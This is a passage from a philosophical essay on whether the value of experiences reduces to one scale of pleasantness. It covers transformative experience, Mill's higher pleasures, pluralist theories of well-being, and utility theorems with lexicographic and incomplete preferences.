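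Pettigrew's method doesn't depend on the one-scale view. His utilities measure how much a person values an outcome, for whatever reason, so a pluralist can use the formula too. The Mystery Closet also fits both views, since its customers report only that they valued the experience. But the one-scale view does make other people's ratings easier to use. Suppose a friend gives the famine film a 6, made up of 2 for pleasantness and 4 for beauty. If the filmgoer cares half as much about beauty as her friend does, the film is worth 4 to her, and she should turn it down for an evening worth 5. To work this out, she needs both parts of the friend's rating, and she needs to know how much she herself cares about beauty. She can learn that from other films, but if the rating included a quality she had never felt, she would have no past experience to tell her how much she cares about it. On the one-scale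 view, the friend has only pleasantness to report, which the filmgoer has felt before.

### Someone has to have the experience

Someone has to eat durian before there can be a rating of it, so a chooser who uses the rating has in a sense passed the work to other people. But once five people have tried the fruit, any number of others can use their ratings without having to imagine anything. The argument for skipping simulation is about what a particular chooser has to do, and it allows that other people have had the experience.

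The objection is stronger when nobody has had the experience, as with the first person to take a new drug. She has no one else's ratings to use. She can reason from similar experiences, but the less the new one resembles them, the less she learns. She can't simulate it either, if Paul is right that people cannot imagine wholly new kinds of experience. She may know only limits on its utility, like those Pettigrew suggests for Vegemite, which must be better than severe pain and not as good as seeing a loved one happy. Sometimes limits are enough to decide. If the new experience has to fall between −10 and 10, she should prefer it to one worth −20 and turn it down for one worth 15. But she can't work out from the limits whether to prefer it to a breakfast worth 5. For that, she has to guess at probabilities or try it.

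The chooser must also have felt better at some times than at others. Someone who had never felt pleasure or pain could see that 6 is more than 5 and choose accordingly, but she would not understand why anyone should care about the difference.

### Whether the number gives her a reason of her own

Paul thinks that something similar goes wrong when ordinary people choose by other people's ratings. In her book, quoted by Pettigrew, she writes that people want to choose "in a way that is true to ourselves", by assessing their preferences from their own point of view. She compares someone who relies on statistics about others to someone who obeys a moral code, or a social group, whose values they don't share. Villiger (2024), in *Transformative Experience*, points out that on Paul's account, even a person who miraculously knew the value of an outcome without simulating it would not be choosing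 authentically. So Paul's objection would remain even if every premise of the argument for skipping simulation were true.

Pettigrew rejects the comparison. Someone who defers to her group replaces her own utilities with the group's, whereas someone who reads the survey of parents uses their utilities to predict her own. If she learned that those parents differed drastically from her in everything else they valued, she would stop relying on them. She would have no reason to stop if she only wanted to follow the majority. Dougherty and colleagues add that "first-personal" deliberation can mean imagining an experience from the inside or aiming to satisfy one's own preferences. They think only the second has a plausible connection with authenticity, and a person can pursue that aim with second-hand evidence. Friedman (2015), in *Epistemically Transformative Experience*, doubts that acting on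 a strong wish for a child is inauthentic, even if the wish came from reading the data. She also notes that people can rationally prefer not to be mauled by a shark without knowing exactly what it is like.

These replies deal well with the worry that relying on other people's evidence makes the choice somebody else's. Paul (2019), in *Reply to Symposiasts*, gives more weight to understanding. She accepts that expert advice can supply the missing value, but not that it helps the chooser understand what the option is like. A blind man who is considering an operation can learn from others that green will be his favourite colour and still not know what seeing green is like. The operation also has drawbacks, since he may find his way around less well and his relationships may change. Paul thinks that knowing the nature of the life he is choosing could help him understand why he is willing to accept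 these drawbacks.

A one-scale theorist can answer that the blind man already understands the part that gives him a reason, because he knows what it is to enjoy something. If sight would bring him more enjoyment than it took away, the look of green adds nothing to his reason, as far as experience goes. This answer assumes that the one-scale view is true. If the look of green would matter to him apart from the pleasure, the rating leaves out part of his reason. Paul could say that understanding one's choices is worthwhile for its own sake, but a one-scale theorist about experience can accept that, as they can for any other knowledge.

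Paul also uses a more disturbing example. People who have had a frontal lobotomy, she writes, seem very happy and content afterwards, but this is obviously not a good reason to have one. A high rating seems to give the chooser no reason to have the operation. But a lobotomy can also damage a person's abilities, relationships and projects, and these losses could outweigh the contentment even if felt utility is all that matters about the experience itself. The chooser would still have good reason to refuse even if she simulated the contentment perfectly and, presumably, found it as pleasant as the patients do.

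The operation changes the person who does the rating, and some welcome experiences do this too. Paul calls an experience *personally transformative* if it changes someone's core preferences. She imagines a happily child-free woman who, according to all the evidence, would think parenthood far better once she had a child. For such cases, Pettigrew proposes a weighted sum of a person's utilities at different times. Suppose the woman rates adopting a child at 2 now and would rate it at 9 afterwards, but would rate staying child-free at 6 both times. With equal weights, staying child-free scores higher, by 12 to 11. If her later utilities count double, adopting scores higher, by 20 to 18. Pettigrew acknowledges that his formula doesn't settle which weights are rational.

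Felt utility doesn't need these weights, because each moment's pleasure can count equally whenever the woman feels it. But she would then have to adopt a child she doesn't want if doing so raised the total, and Paul objects that this amounts to giving up her present self for another one. Paul advises her to ask whether she wants to discover what that other life is like, and her answer need not depend on how pleasant it would be.

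## The case that experience matters beyond how good it feels

Paul's advice relies on the idea that a person might choose an experience for reasons besides its pleasantness. Other philosophers have defended that idea with arguments that vary widely in strength. Many of these arguments are about how well someone's life goes and don't involve anyone making a choice.

### Mill's higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill agreed with Bentham that happiness consists of pleasure. But in reply to critics who called hedonism a doctrine fit only for swine, he argued that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. If only the amount of pleasure counts, then enough of a very simple pleasure must outweigh any human life. Van der Deijl (2018) retells the philosopher Roger Crisp's modern version of this objection in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?* A soul waiting to be born can have the life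 of the composer Joseph Haydn, which is long, successful and enjoyable, or the life of an oyster, which feels one faint pleasure for as many years as the soul likes. If Haydn averages 5 units of felt utility an hour over 77 years and the oyster averages 0.01, the oyster's total exceeds his after 38,500 years, yet many people would still choose Haydn's life.

Mill compares the quality of two pleasures by relying on competent judges, who know both well. If they prefer one even though it comes with more discontent, and would not give it up for any amount of the other, Mill calls it the higher pleasure. He expects such judges to choose the pleasures of the mind over those of the body. A fool might disagree, but Mill thinks this is because a fool knows only one side of the comparison.

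Scholars disagree about what the judges are detecting, as van der Deijl explains in his earlier paper on Mill. Jonathan Riley thinks that higher pleasures feel infinitely more pleasurable than lower ones. Christoph Schmidt-Petri thinks that Mill was making a point about evidence. On his reading, two pleasures can be equally long and intense while one contains more pleasure, and only someone who has had both can tell. Both readings treat quality as a quantity of pleasure that measuring duration and intensity would miss. Riley's version is hard to believe, since reading poetry doesn't seem to feel infinitely better than playing pushpin, a simple children's game. Saying that poetry is infinitely better without feeling that way would add a second scale, and G. E. Moore objected in 1903 that anyone who counts quality as well as pleasure has given up the claim that pleasure alone is good.

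Crisp tries to answer the swine objection with a single scale of enjoyment. Shepherd, in *Consciousness and Moral Status*, describes Crisp's example of a woman who has just drunk a cool glass of lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. She ranks the novel as more enjoyable and may insist that no amount of lemonade could match it, because of the novel's wit, syntax and characters. Crisp thinks these features make the reading good by making it enjoyable, and that only enjoyment makes an experience good for the person who has it.

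This reply defends the one-scale view well, except for the words "no amount". Van der Deijl points out that feelings happen at particular times. If the oyster feels the same at every moment, it gets the same pleasure at every moment, and the total must eventually pass any finite amount. A one-scale theorist who adds up moments as Edgeworth did has to accept that the oyster's life eventually becomes the better one. She can add that people's intuitions about a life of 38,500 years may be unreliable.

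Mill's test can't show whether quality is a second scale. The judges would make the same choice whether they valued poetry for something besides pleasure or got more pleasure from it. Choosing poetry despite the extra discontent doesn't settle the question, because the extra pleasure might outweigh the discontent. As with the filmgoer's choice, we would need a separate measure of how pleasant they found the poetry to distinguish the two explanations.

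### Primitive values and the value of finding out

In a passage that Kauppinen quotes, Paul says that the values of experiences are primitive and "do not reduce to anything else". Paul thinks they can rest on *cognitive phenomenology*, which is what it is like to think or understand something. She has in mind especially rich experiences that combine beliefs, emotions and desires. A mother watching her daughter's first school play might have such an experience, with pride, memories and worry mixed together.

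Calling these values primitive states the pluralist view without arguing for it. Paul also assumes that an experience has this sort of value only if it represents the world correctly or comes about in the right way, which makes her values harder to use as evidence for that view. Kauppinen objects that an accurate experience and a perfect illusion feel exactly alike, so they must be equally valuable as experiences. Van der Deijl accepts this point, though he disagrees with Kauppinen about almost everything else here. Paul could reply that the value of an experience depends on more than how it feels. But the additional value would lie in the person's relation to the world, and the pluralist view is about felt features.

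Paul has another proposal, *revelatory value*, which is the value of finding out what an experience is like or what sort of person one will become by having it. She offers it as a basis for choosing when people cannot know in advance what the options will be like. Kauppinen agrees that such knowledge is good but thinks it counts for little in a large decision. Nobody, he says, should have a child in order to find out whether they love or hate having one. (Paul has told him that she does not fully endorse the claim that revelatory value is enough to justify such choices.)

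Revelatory value might still change a small decision. The person at breakfast in Thailand expected 4.4 units of felt utility from durian and 5 from pineapple, so on felt utility alone she would choose pineapple. If finding out what durian tastes like is worth 1 unit to her, durian comes to 5.4 and is the better choice. A one-scale theorist can say that she chooses durian for the sake of knowledge, just as the filmgoer wants to know what happened in the village. This knowledge is unusual, though, because on Paul's account she can get it only by eating the fruit. She can also take its value into account without simulating the taste, because she can be sure that she will find out what durian tastes like, whatever the taste turns out to be.

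### Beauty, novelty and compassion

Van der Deijl offers a more developed theory. He agrees with many hedonists that only experience can affect how well someone's life goes for her, but he thinks experience contains goods besides pleasure. His open-ended list includes novelty, self-understanding, aesthetic value and the experience of human compassion. One of his examples is Porky, a character invented by the philosopher Fred Feldman, who spends all his time in a pigsty, greatly enjoying obscene sexual activities. Van der Deijl thinks Porky's life is not very good for him, mostly because he never experiences human warmth. He makes a similar point about people with Alzheimer's disease who seem stuck in a joyful mood. They may feel more pleasure than most people, but they have lost the ability to connect their experiences and understand them.

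The theory still gives pleasure a special place. Up to a certain level of well-being, only the balance of pleasure over pain counts, which explains why a lack of beauty may matter little to someone in agony. Above that level, the other goods add more and more, but only to experiences that also contain some pleasure. If the level is 10 units, Porky, with 40 units of pleasure and nothing else, stays at 10, while someone with 15 units of pleasure and a life full of friends and music rises above it. Van der Deijl leaves open whether all these goods fit on one index.

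Bramble tries to account for novelty without giving up hedonism. He holds that a pleasure adds to a person's lifetime well-being only if it feels pleasurable in a way that is new to her, so Porky gains little from repeating himself. He compares pleasure to colourfulness. A miniature copy of a bright Jackson Pollock painting can be more colourful than a huge Rothko in one or two drab colours. Van der Deijl rejects the comparison, arguing that a meal of many small dishes that taste merely fine may be better than a plate of your favourite food, but is not more pleasurable. If he is right about the meal, variety can make an experience better without making it more pleasurable.

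These examples concern well-being. Porky is perfectly happy in his pigsty, so his life could lack something important without this affecting what he does. That lack would bear on what he has reason to choose only if people have reason to choose what is good for them.

Van der Deijl also describes an artist who chooses aesthetic appreciation with some suffering over being comfortable and experiencing nothing beautiful. Van der Deijl thinks ordinary people make a milder version of this choice when they spend an evening watching Ingmar Bergman's *Scenes from a Marriage* instead of a feel-good film. In one episode, a husband tells his wife, who thought their marriage was good, that he loves another woman and is leaving on a long trip with her. She begs to see a picture of the woman, and he eventually shows her one. The philosopher Aaron Smuts, whom van der Deijl quotes, says he wants the overall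 experience of this episode while he is having it, but would not call it "in any way pleasurable".

Some theories of pleasure would count Smuts's experience as pleasant anyway, because they define a pleasant experience as one that a person wants for its own sake while having it. Van der Deijl distinguishes two versions of this definition. The first requires the person to want the way her feelings feel, while the second requires only that she want the experience as a whole. Smuts does not want the feeling of devastation for itself, so his evening is pleasant only under the second version.

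Van der Deijl rejects that version because he thinks pleasure belongs to feelings, which are only part of an experience. When he looks out of the window on a sunny autumn day and sees the trees turning auburn for the first time that year, he feels pleasure, but saying so doesn't fully describe the experience. He also thinks that calling every valued experience "pleasure" makes trade-offs impossible to describe. The artist would merely be swapping one pleasure for another, and nobody could say he suffers for his art.

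A one-scale theorist can explain the artist's choice without the broad definition by saying that he puts up with the suffering because he enjoys the aesthetic experience so much. Suppose comfort would give him 5 units, and the aesthetic experience would give him 9 units of enjoyment and 3 of suffering. The aesthetic experience then totals 6, so on the one-scale view he will choose it. The pluralist needs an artist who would make the same choice if the total were 4. Such an artist is easy to imagine, but van der Deijl's example doesn't show that real artists are like that.

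### Experience without pleasure or displeasure

Other arguments are meant to separate the value of being conscious from the value of feeling good. In a passage that Shepherd quotes, Charles Siewert asks readers to choose between staying conscious and having an operation that permanently removes all conscious experience. After the operation they would be what philosophers call zombies, behaving as before and keeping every benefit that doesn't consist in experience. Siewert expects most people to refuse the operation and concludes that they value experience for its own sake. Neil Levy finds it very hard to judge how much it matters that a zombie would still respond to colours and sounds but not feel them.

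Even if Siewert is right, a one-scale theorist would refuse the operation too. It removes pleasure along with everything else, so for most people it would reduce felt utility from a positive amount to zero. To deal with this, Kriegel changes the example in *The Value of Consciousness* so that the patient can either become a zombie overnight or stay conscious and have considerably more pain and frustration than pleasure from then on. Kriegel thinks most people would stay conscious, as long as the pain was not overwhelming. If the conscious life averaged −2 units an hour and the zombie's life 0, they would be choosing the lower felt utility. He takes this to suggest that people value consciousness as such.

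This example does involve a choice, but a fear of death could explain it. Kriegel himself says there is a perfectly good sense in which a person's life is over once she becomes a zombie. People often want to live through bad years because they don't want to die, and that wish need not depend on any particular feature of their experience in those years.

In *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies has the opposite intuition about a related case. If an accident were going to leave him in a permanent coma, he would have no preference between complete unconsciousness and experiencing only a monotonous tune going round in his head. If consciousness were good as such, the tune should be better than unconsciousness. Smithies thinks people who refuse Siewert's operation want to keep particular kinds of experience, such as the pleasures of drinking wine or thinking about philosophy.

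If consciousness has a value of its own, that value would rarely affect a choice between two experiences. The filmgoer will be conscious during both films, so the value is the same for both unless one is longer. It might matter to someone deciding whether to sleep through a dull flight, but even she could add a fixed amount for every hour awake without working out what those hours would be like. Kriegel's example could therefore refute the one-scale view without giving anyone much reason to simulate.

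Chalmers, in *Sentience and Moral Status*, imagines conscious beings who never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or suffering. He calls them Vulcans, after the unemotional people in *Star Trek*. They perceive, think and act, and they may devote themselves to science or to helping others because they judge these things important. Chalmers would certainly not choose to become a Vulcan, because he thinks their experience is greatly impoverished. But he thinks their lives matter about as much as human lives, and that it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

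Smithies replies that destroying a rainforest for convenience would also be monstrous, although nothing is good or bad for the rainforest itself in the way that things are good or bad for a person. To test whether consciousness is enough for a being to have welfare, he describes the Blob, which drifts along the ocean floor, has sensations and simple thoughts, and is indifferent to everything, including its own survival. Putting red objects in front of it would do it no good, and Smithies thinks destroying it would do it no harm. He concludes that a being has welfare only if it has desires or similar attitudes that give it reasons to act. He also thinks attitudes can give such reasons only if they dispose the being to feel pleasure or displeasure, so Vulcans have no welfare either.

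Unlike Blobs, Vulcans make choices. Every option has a felt utility of zero for them, so something else must move a Vulcan who prefers one experiment to another. Chalmers cites neuroscience research on which wanting and liking can each occur without the other. But a Vulcan who works on a vaccine because it judges vaccines to be important is moved by a judgement about the world, and may not care how the work feels. The pluralist would need a Vulcan who prefers looking at a red wall to a grey one purely for the experience. On Smithies's account, even that Vulcan would have no reason to prefer the red wall, whatever motivated it.

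Smithies thinks that a being must be able to feel pleasure or displeasure before anything can be good for it. He is not defending the one-scale view, however, because his claim allows things other than pleasure to be good for a being with that capacity.

### What the experience of thinking adds

In *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, Lennon imagines a woman who, halfway through a dinner with close friends, stops having any experience of thinking or understanding. She behaves as before and keeps her other experiences, such as the taste of the wine, but there is no longer anything it is like for her to get a joke or follow the conversation. Lennon thinks the woman's welfare drops sharply, though not to zero.

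This would be a problem for the one-scale view if the experience of thinking were good in itself. Lennon argues that it is not, using the example of Kim, a coma patient whose whole conscious life consists of random numerals running through the mind. Kim neither likes nor wants the numerals, and they don't seem to do Kim any good. Lennon thinks the experience of thinking matters because it widens what people can consciously enjoy or want. Without it, the woman at dinner could enjoy the taste of the wine, but not the fact that someone gave her the bottle to thank her for her teaching.

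Lennon points out that hedonists can accept this explanation, because the woman loses a great many pleasures. Her dinner would be evidence for pluralism only if other pleasures replaced them. Suppose she was getting 3 units of pleasure an hour from the food and 5 from the conversation, and after the change she gets 8 from better food alone. Anyone who thinks she is still worse off, as far as her experience goes, should reject the one-scale view of what is good for her. The case would also count against the view as an account of what moves people only if, knowing all this beforehand, she would turn down even better food, worth 9 units, to keep experiencing the conversation.

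### Kauppinen's challenge

Kauppinen thinks that people who value novelty or richness for its own sake are making a mistake, and he offers an *error theory* to explain why they make it. New experiences are often pleasant, and repetition tends to dull the pleasure. *Groundhog Day* is fun the first time but less fun after several viewings, so people look for something else. Novelty seems to lose its appeal when it brings no pleasure. Mary, the colour scientist, would no doubt be delighted to see red for the first time. But Kauppinen doubts that it would be good for her to see a slightly different new colour every day for the rest of her life, since she would hardly enjoy such a life. Rich experiences can also teach people something, and what they learn may be what they value.

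He also challenges pluralists to name a rich and developed experience that is good for someone even though she doesn't enjoy it in any way. If you watched *Macbeth* attentively but neither enjoyed it nor got anything further from it, he asks, "what would be in it for you?" Exquisite torture might also be rich and developed, but that would not make it good for you.

Shepherd's example of Koharu seems to support him. She is an expert wine taster who used to love wine, but lately her emotions have gone flat. She can still recognise an excellent wine, but she takes no joy in it and says that "there's nothing good about it".

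A pluralist can agree with Kauppinen about all these cases. Suppose the value of an evening is its pleasantness multiplied by one plus its beauty. An evening with a beauty of 0.5 and no pleasantness is then worth 0 × 1.5 = 0, the same as an evening with neither. But if two evenings both have a pleasantness of 6, the one with a beauty of 0.5 is worth 9 and the one with no beauty is worth 6. Pluralism only requires that beauty make a difference between equally pleasant evenings, and here it does, even though it adds nothing to a joyless one.

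Van der Deijl's theory resembles this formula, since his extra goods count only alongside some pleasure. Shepherd similarly thinks that an experience has value in itself only if it involves emotion, pleasure or pain, but that its value also depends on its other features. A widow's grief is terrible partly because she is aware of whom she has lost. Shepherd thinks that if a neurological disorder gave her the same painful feelings without that awareness, her experience would be bad, but far less bad. A one-scale theorist can answer that the death is a misfortune in its own right, and that pain without the awareness would probably not feel the same.

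Kauppinen could also say that if beauty adds nothing without enjoyment, the simplest explanation is that it matters only because people enjoy it. Van der Deijl replies that a simpler theory is no improvement if it misdescribes what makes a life go well. Simplicity is a reason to prefer Kauppinen's view until someone finds a difference in value between equally enjoyable experiences. But Kauppinen can't rule out such a difference by pointing to experiences that nobody enjoys.

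Some pluralists try to meet the challenge directly. Besser (2023), in *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, argues that interesting experiences are valuable in the same way as pleasant ones, but that being interesting is a distinct value from being pleasant. Besser has also argued that an activity that interests people with Alzheimer's disease can be good for them even if it gives them no pleasure. *Do All Interesting Experiences Add to the Quality of Life?* questions whether such an experience could be good for a patient if it had no positive resonance for her. If it needs that resonance to be good for her, it is less clear that Besser has found something good that the patient doesn't enjoy in any way.

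Smuts's experience of *Scenes from a Marriage* is a better answer to Kauppinen, because Smuts says he wants the experience even though it isn't pleasurable. Kauppinen could reply that Smuts is learning something about marriage. To rule that out as his reason, one would have to ask Smuts whether he would still want to watch the episode if he knew it would teach him nothing and he would forget it by morning. But Kauppinen can't insist that Smuts must be enjoying it because he wants it without adopting the broad definition of pleasure that van der Deijl rejects.

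The example is awkward for van der Deijl too. On his theory, beauty adds to well-being only in experiences that contain some pleasure, so the episode does Smuts no good even though he wants to watch it. The example could still show that something besides pleasantness motivates him. Porky's life, by contrast, may lack something good that never motivates him.

Besser (2020) describes a woman called Natalya who would always choose the unexpected over the safe. As a result, her family has had to stay in some seedy motels, which even she can find unpleasant. But her aim was always to feel a range of emotions, not to have pleasant experiences. If she books trips knowing they will feel worse overall than a safe holiday would, something besides pleasantness is affecting her choices. But she may dislike the motels and still enjoy the trips more than a week in a comfortable hotel.

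## What the mathematics of utility shows

Economists can represent the choices of any sufficiently consistent person by giving each option a single number, its preference utility. The theorem behind this assumes nothing about how anything feels, so it doesn't support the one-scale view, even though the filmgoer's love of comfort, beauty and novelty all end up in the same number.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

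John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theorem in the 1940s. It concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome a probability. (A certain outcome counts as a lottery with only one prize.) Write p ≿ q if a person likes lottery p at least as much as q, p ≻ q if she prefers p, and p ~ q if she is indifferent. For a probability α, the compound lottery αp + (1 − α)q gives her p with probability α and q otherwise. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, state the four axioms like this:

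- *Completeness*: for any p and q, p ≿ q or q ≿ p. She can compare any two lotteries.
- *Transitivity*: if p ≿ q and q ≿ r, then p ≿ r.
- *Independence*: for any α below 1, αp + (1 − α)q ≿ αp + (1 − α)r if and only if q ≿ r. When two gambles share the same chance of the same prize, she ignores that prize and compares the rest.
- *Continuity*: if p ≿ q ≿ r, then αp + (1 − α)r ~ q for some α. Some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good to her as the one in between.

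A person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that u(p) ≥ u(q) exactly when p ≿ q, and

u(p) = Σ p(o)u(o),

where the sum runs over the outcomes o and p(o) is the probability of each. In other words, she chooses as if she were maximising the average of u. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit, so au + b does just as well for any positive a. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives computer-checked proofs of the theorem.

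People sometimes violate the axioms, most famously in the Allais paradox. Many prefer a lottery in which all 100 tickets pay $1 million to one in which 89 pay $1 million, ten pay $5 million and one pays nothing. But if those 89 tickets pay nothing in either lottery, many of the same people prefer ten tickets that pay $5 million to eleven that pay $1 million. In each choice, the 89 tickets pay the same in both lotteries, so the Independence axiom rules out the switch.

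*Utilities*, a textbook chapter, explains how to find the numbers for someone who satisfies the axioms. Suppose the filmgoer prefers the famine film to the comedy, and the comedy to an evening of ironing. The famine film gets 1 and the ironing gets 0. She then chooses between the comedy for certain and a lottery between the famine film and the ironing, and the odds are adjusted until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the famine film has a 75 per cent chance, the comedy gets 0.75. On a scale from 0 to 8, it would get 6.

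These numbers are a poor guide to feeling, even for someone who cares only about pleasantness. Felt utility has a natural zero, where an experience feels neither good nor bad. The theorem allows the zero to be put anywhere, so three miserable evenings can all get positive numbers. The numbers also depend on the person's attitude to risk. Suppose three evenings have felt utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and a cautious woman won't trade the middle one for a lottery between the other two unless the chance of the best is at least 70 per cent. The middle evening then gets 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, although its pleasantness is halfway between that of the other two.

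### One number from two features

Suppose the filmgoer cares about two features of an evening: its pleasantness, which is its felt utility, and its richness, or how much there is in it to notice and understand. Evening A has a pleasantness of 8 and a richness of 0. Evening B has a pleasantness of 6 and a richness of 4. She values evenings by the formula

V = pleasantness + 0.5 × richness.

A scores 8 and B scores 6 + 2 = 8, so she is indifferent between them. If she ranks lotteries by their average V, she satisfies all four axioms and V represents her preferences. V is a *formal* currency, in Sripada's terms, whether or not her brain also computes it as a *mechanistic* one.

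Still, nobody could work out V from pleasantness alone. Evening C, with a pleasantness of 6 and a richness of 0, feels as good as B but has a V of only 6. She would choose B over a dinner with a pleasantness of 7 and no richness, but she would choose that dinner over C. B and C have the same felt utility but lead to different choices, so richness is not reducible to felt utility for her. The one-scale view is therefore false of her, even though her choices are consistent.

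The formula for V adds richness and pleasantness together, and the axioms do not determine which of them is the real quantity. V therefore gives no more reason to conclude that richness counts only as a kind of pleasantness than to conclude the reverse.

Suppose she remembers only that each evening scored 8. After a month of dull work she cares more about richness, and its weight rises from 0.5 to 1. A still scores 8, but B now scores 10. If she relies on the old scores, she will treat the evenings as equal and may pick A. To correct B's score, she needs to know its richness, which she can't recover from the 8.

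A stored felt utility can also go out of date, since bread is less pleasant after a large meal, but a new reading of pleasantness would correct it. In this example, new readings would still be 8 and 6, yet she would choose the evening rated 6. A one-scale theorist could reply that caring more about richness just means enjoying it more, so B must have become more pleasant. That may often be true, but her choice alone can't establish how B feels.

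### Which utility could spare the simulation

Anyone who hopes to choose without simulation therefore faces a dilemma. Preference utility exists for every agent who satisfies the axioms, and it includes everything she cares about. But it summarises her preferences between experiences, so she needs to have those preferences first. To find her preference utility for durian, the person at breakfast in Thailand would have to decide whether she prefers pineapple for certain to, say, a 70 per cent chance of durian and a 30 per cent chance of going hungry. If she can't decide because she has no idea what durian is like, she can't find its preference utility. She might be able to learn its felt utility from other people's ratings, but felt utility may leave out some of what she cares about.

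She could try borrowing other people's preference utilities instead, but the theorem gives each person a separate scale, with its own zero and unit. In *Utilities*, Alice and Bob give the same number to the book they would most like to read. Alice might love the book, while Bob might find it miserable and the alternatives even worse. Averaging their numbers would be meaningless without an assumption that connects the two scales.

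Durian eaters can partly solve this problem by comparing durian with fruits she also knows. If they share her ranking of mango, pineapple and banana, their ranking of durian is some evidence of what hers would be. But on the pluralist view, they have to resemble her in everything they value in an experience, not only in what they find pleasant.

### Orderings that no single number can represent

Some preferences have no numerical representation. A *lexicographic* ordering ranks options the way a dictionary ranks words, by one feature first and by the next only if there is a tie. Mill's judges may have an ordering like this if they would not give up a higher pleasure for any amount of a lower one.

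Suppose richness x and pleasantness y can each take any value from 0 to 1, and that richness comes first. Then (x, y) ≻ (x′, y′) if x > x′, or if x = x′ and y > y′. Suppose also that some real-valued function u represents this ordering. For each x, the evening (x, 1) is better than (x, 0), so u(x, 1) > u(x, 0). We can therefore choose a rational number q(x), that is, a fraction of whole numbers, between these two values.

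Now take a higher level of richness, x′. Even the least pleasant evening at x′ is better than the most pleasant evening at x, so

q(x) < u(x, 1) < u(x′, 0) < q(x′).

Each level of richness therefore gets its own rational number. The rational numbers are countable, meaning they can be put in a list that eventually reaches each one, but no list can contain every real number between 0 and 1. There are thus fewer rational numbers than levels of richness, so u cannot exist.

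The proof needs continuous features. If the filmgoer could distinguish only ten levels of each, numbered 0 to 9, then 10x + y would represent her ordering. Real people can probably distinguish only finitely many levels, so a one-scale theorist might dismiss the proof as a curiosity.

But chance causes trouble even with three options. Suppose a woman ranks a novel with a glass of lemonade above the novel alone, and the novel alone above having neither, and that no amount of lemonade could make up for losing the novel. Offer her the novel for certain, or a gamble that gives her the novel and the lemonade with probability α and nothing otherwise. She refuses the gamble if α is less than 1, because it puts the novel at risk, and accepts it if α is 1. She is not indifferent at any probability, so she violates Continuity. A lexicographic ordering like hers is extreme. She would turn down the lemonade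 to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of losing the novel, and few people care about any ordinary experience in that way.

According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences satisfying the three axioms other than Continuity still have an expected utility, but each option gets a list of numbers instead of one. To compare two lotteries, one averages each entry and then compares the lists lexicographically, so a later entry matters only when all the earlier ones tie. The woman's options might get (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 0), where the first number is for the novel and the second is for the lemonade. Adding a fixed multiple of an earlier entry to a later one in every list doesn't change the ranking.

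If a chooser ranks options by pleasantness and uses richness only to break ties, richness is not reducible to utility, but it affects her choice only when two options are exactly equally pleasant, so she would hardly ever go wrong by ignoring it. If she ranks by richness first, pleasantness only breaks ties and a rating of it would almost never help her choose.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend Hausner's theorem to an agent who goes through a series of events, a setting that researchers use for learning machines. They add an axiom they call Memorylessness. It requires that past events never change how the agent ranks possible futures, unless an event is final and makes everything after it irrelevant. They prove that the utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ then has the form

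u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

Here r(e) is a list of rewards for the event, and Γ(e) is a table of numbers that adjusts how much later events count. In the simplest case, one outcome is so bad that the agent rejects any risk of it, and two numbers per outcome are enough. The terrible outcome gets (−1, 0), and a safe outcome worth 10 gets (0, 10). A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of the terrible outcome and a 99 per cent chance of 10 averages (−0.01, 9.9). This is worse than a safe outcome worth 1, because its first number, −0.01, is less than 0.

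Memorylessness is a strong assumption about experience. Someone might prefer a comedy to a documentary tonight, but prefer the documentary if she had seen the comedy yesterday. Her ranking depends on her past, so she violates the axiom. Anyone who values novelty or enjoys things less the second time is likely to violate it. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that lexicographic goals suit only cases in which the agent can't trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be uncommon.

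Some preferences can't be represented even by a list of numbers. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2026) gives the example of gathering food while keeping risk within a survival budget. Similarly, a filmgoer might want as much excitement as possible, provided that her chance of a panic attack is no more than 10 per cent. A horror film carries a 20 per cent chance, so she chooses a comedy instead. Now suppose she picks a film and then tosses a coin, staying safely at home if it lands heads and seeing the film if it lands tails. The horror film now gives her only a 10 per cent chance of panic overall, so she picks it. Adding the same chance of staying at home to both options has reversed her preference, which violates Independence.

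This woman may care only about good and bad feelings, so a preference without a numerical representation doesn't prove that something besides valence matters. It does count against the one-scale view's other claim, that felt utility enters into choice as a single quantity.

### Preferences with gaps

Philosophers have many doubts about Completeness. Whether people violate it depends partly on what "preference" means, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains. If preferences are just patterns of choice, Completeness holds automatically, because a person who has to choose will choose something. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, she may choose without having one.

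An observer can tell a gap in someone's preferences from indifference by making one option slightly better. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, describes a person who is indifferent between two pots that each contain ten dollar bills. If a dollar is added to either pot, she will prefer that pot. But if she can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not help her decide.

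Ruth Chang calls the corresponding argument about value the *small-improvement argument*. *Incommensurable Values* (Andersson and Hsieh 2025) illustrates it with Joseph Raz's example of choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one. But the improved legal career doesn't seem better either, so the two original careers can't be equally good.

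If experiences counted only through a precise amount of felt utility, no such gap could exist between two experiences. Either one would be more pleasant or they would be equally pleasant, and any improvement would break a tie. A one-scale theorist can explain in several ways why people hesitate anyway. The filmgoer may not know how pleasant each evening will be. This explains her hesitation only if her estimates are also rough, because with a precise estimate for each evening, a small improvement to one of two equally rated evenings would still decide her choice. "More pleasant" may also be vague, as "bald" is, so that borderline cases have no definite answer. Broome explains apparent incommensurability in general by vagueness, though the principle behind his main argument has attracted many counterexamples.

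A pluralist can explain the gap by supposing that the filmgoer has no exact weight for richness. Perhaps any weight from 0.25 to 0.75 seems reasonable to her, and she prefers one evening to another only if it scores higher at every weight in that range. Economists call this a *multi-utility* model. Evening A scores 8 whatever the weight, while B scores from 7 to 9 depending on the weight, so she has no preference. Raising the pleasantness of A to 8.5 doesn't change that, but raising it to 9.5 makes her prefer A, because A then scores higher than B throughout the range.

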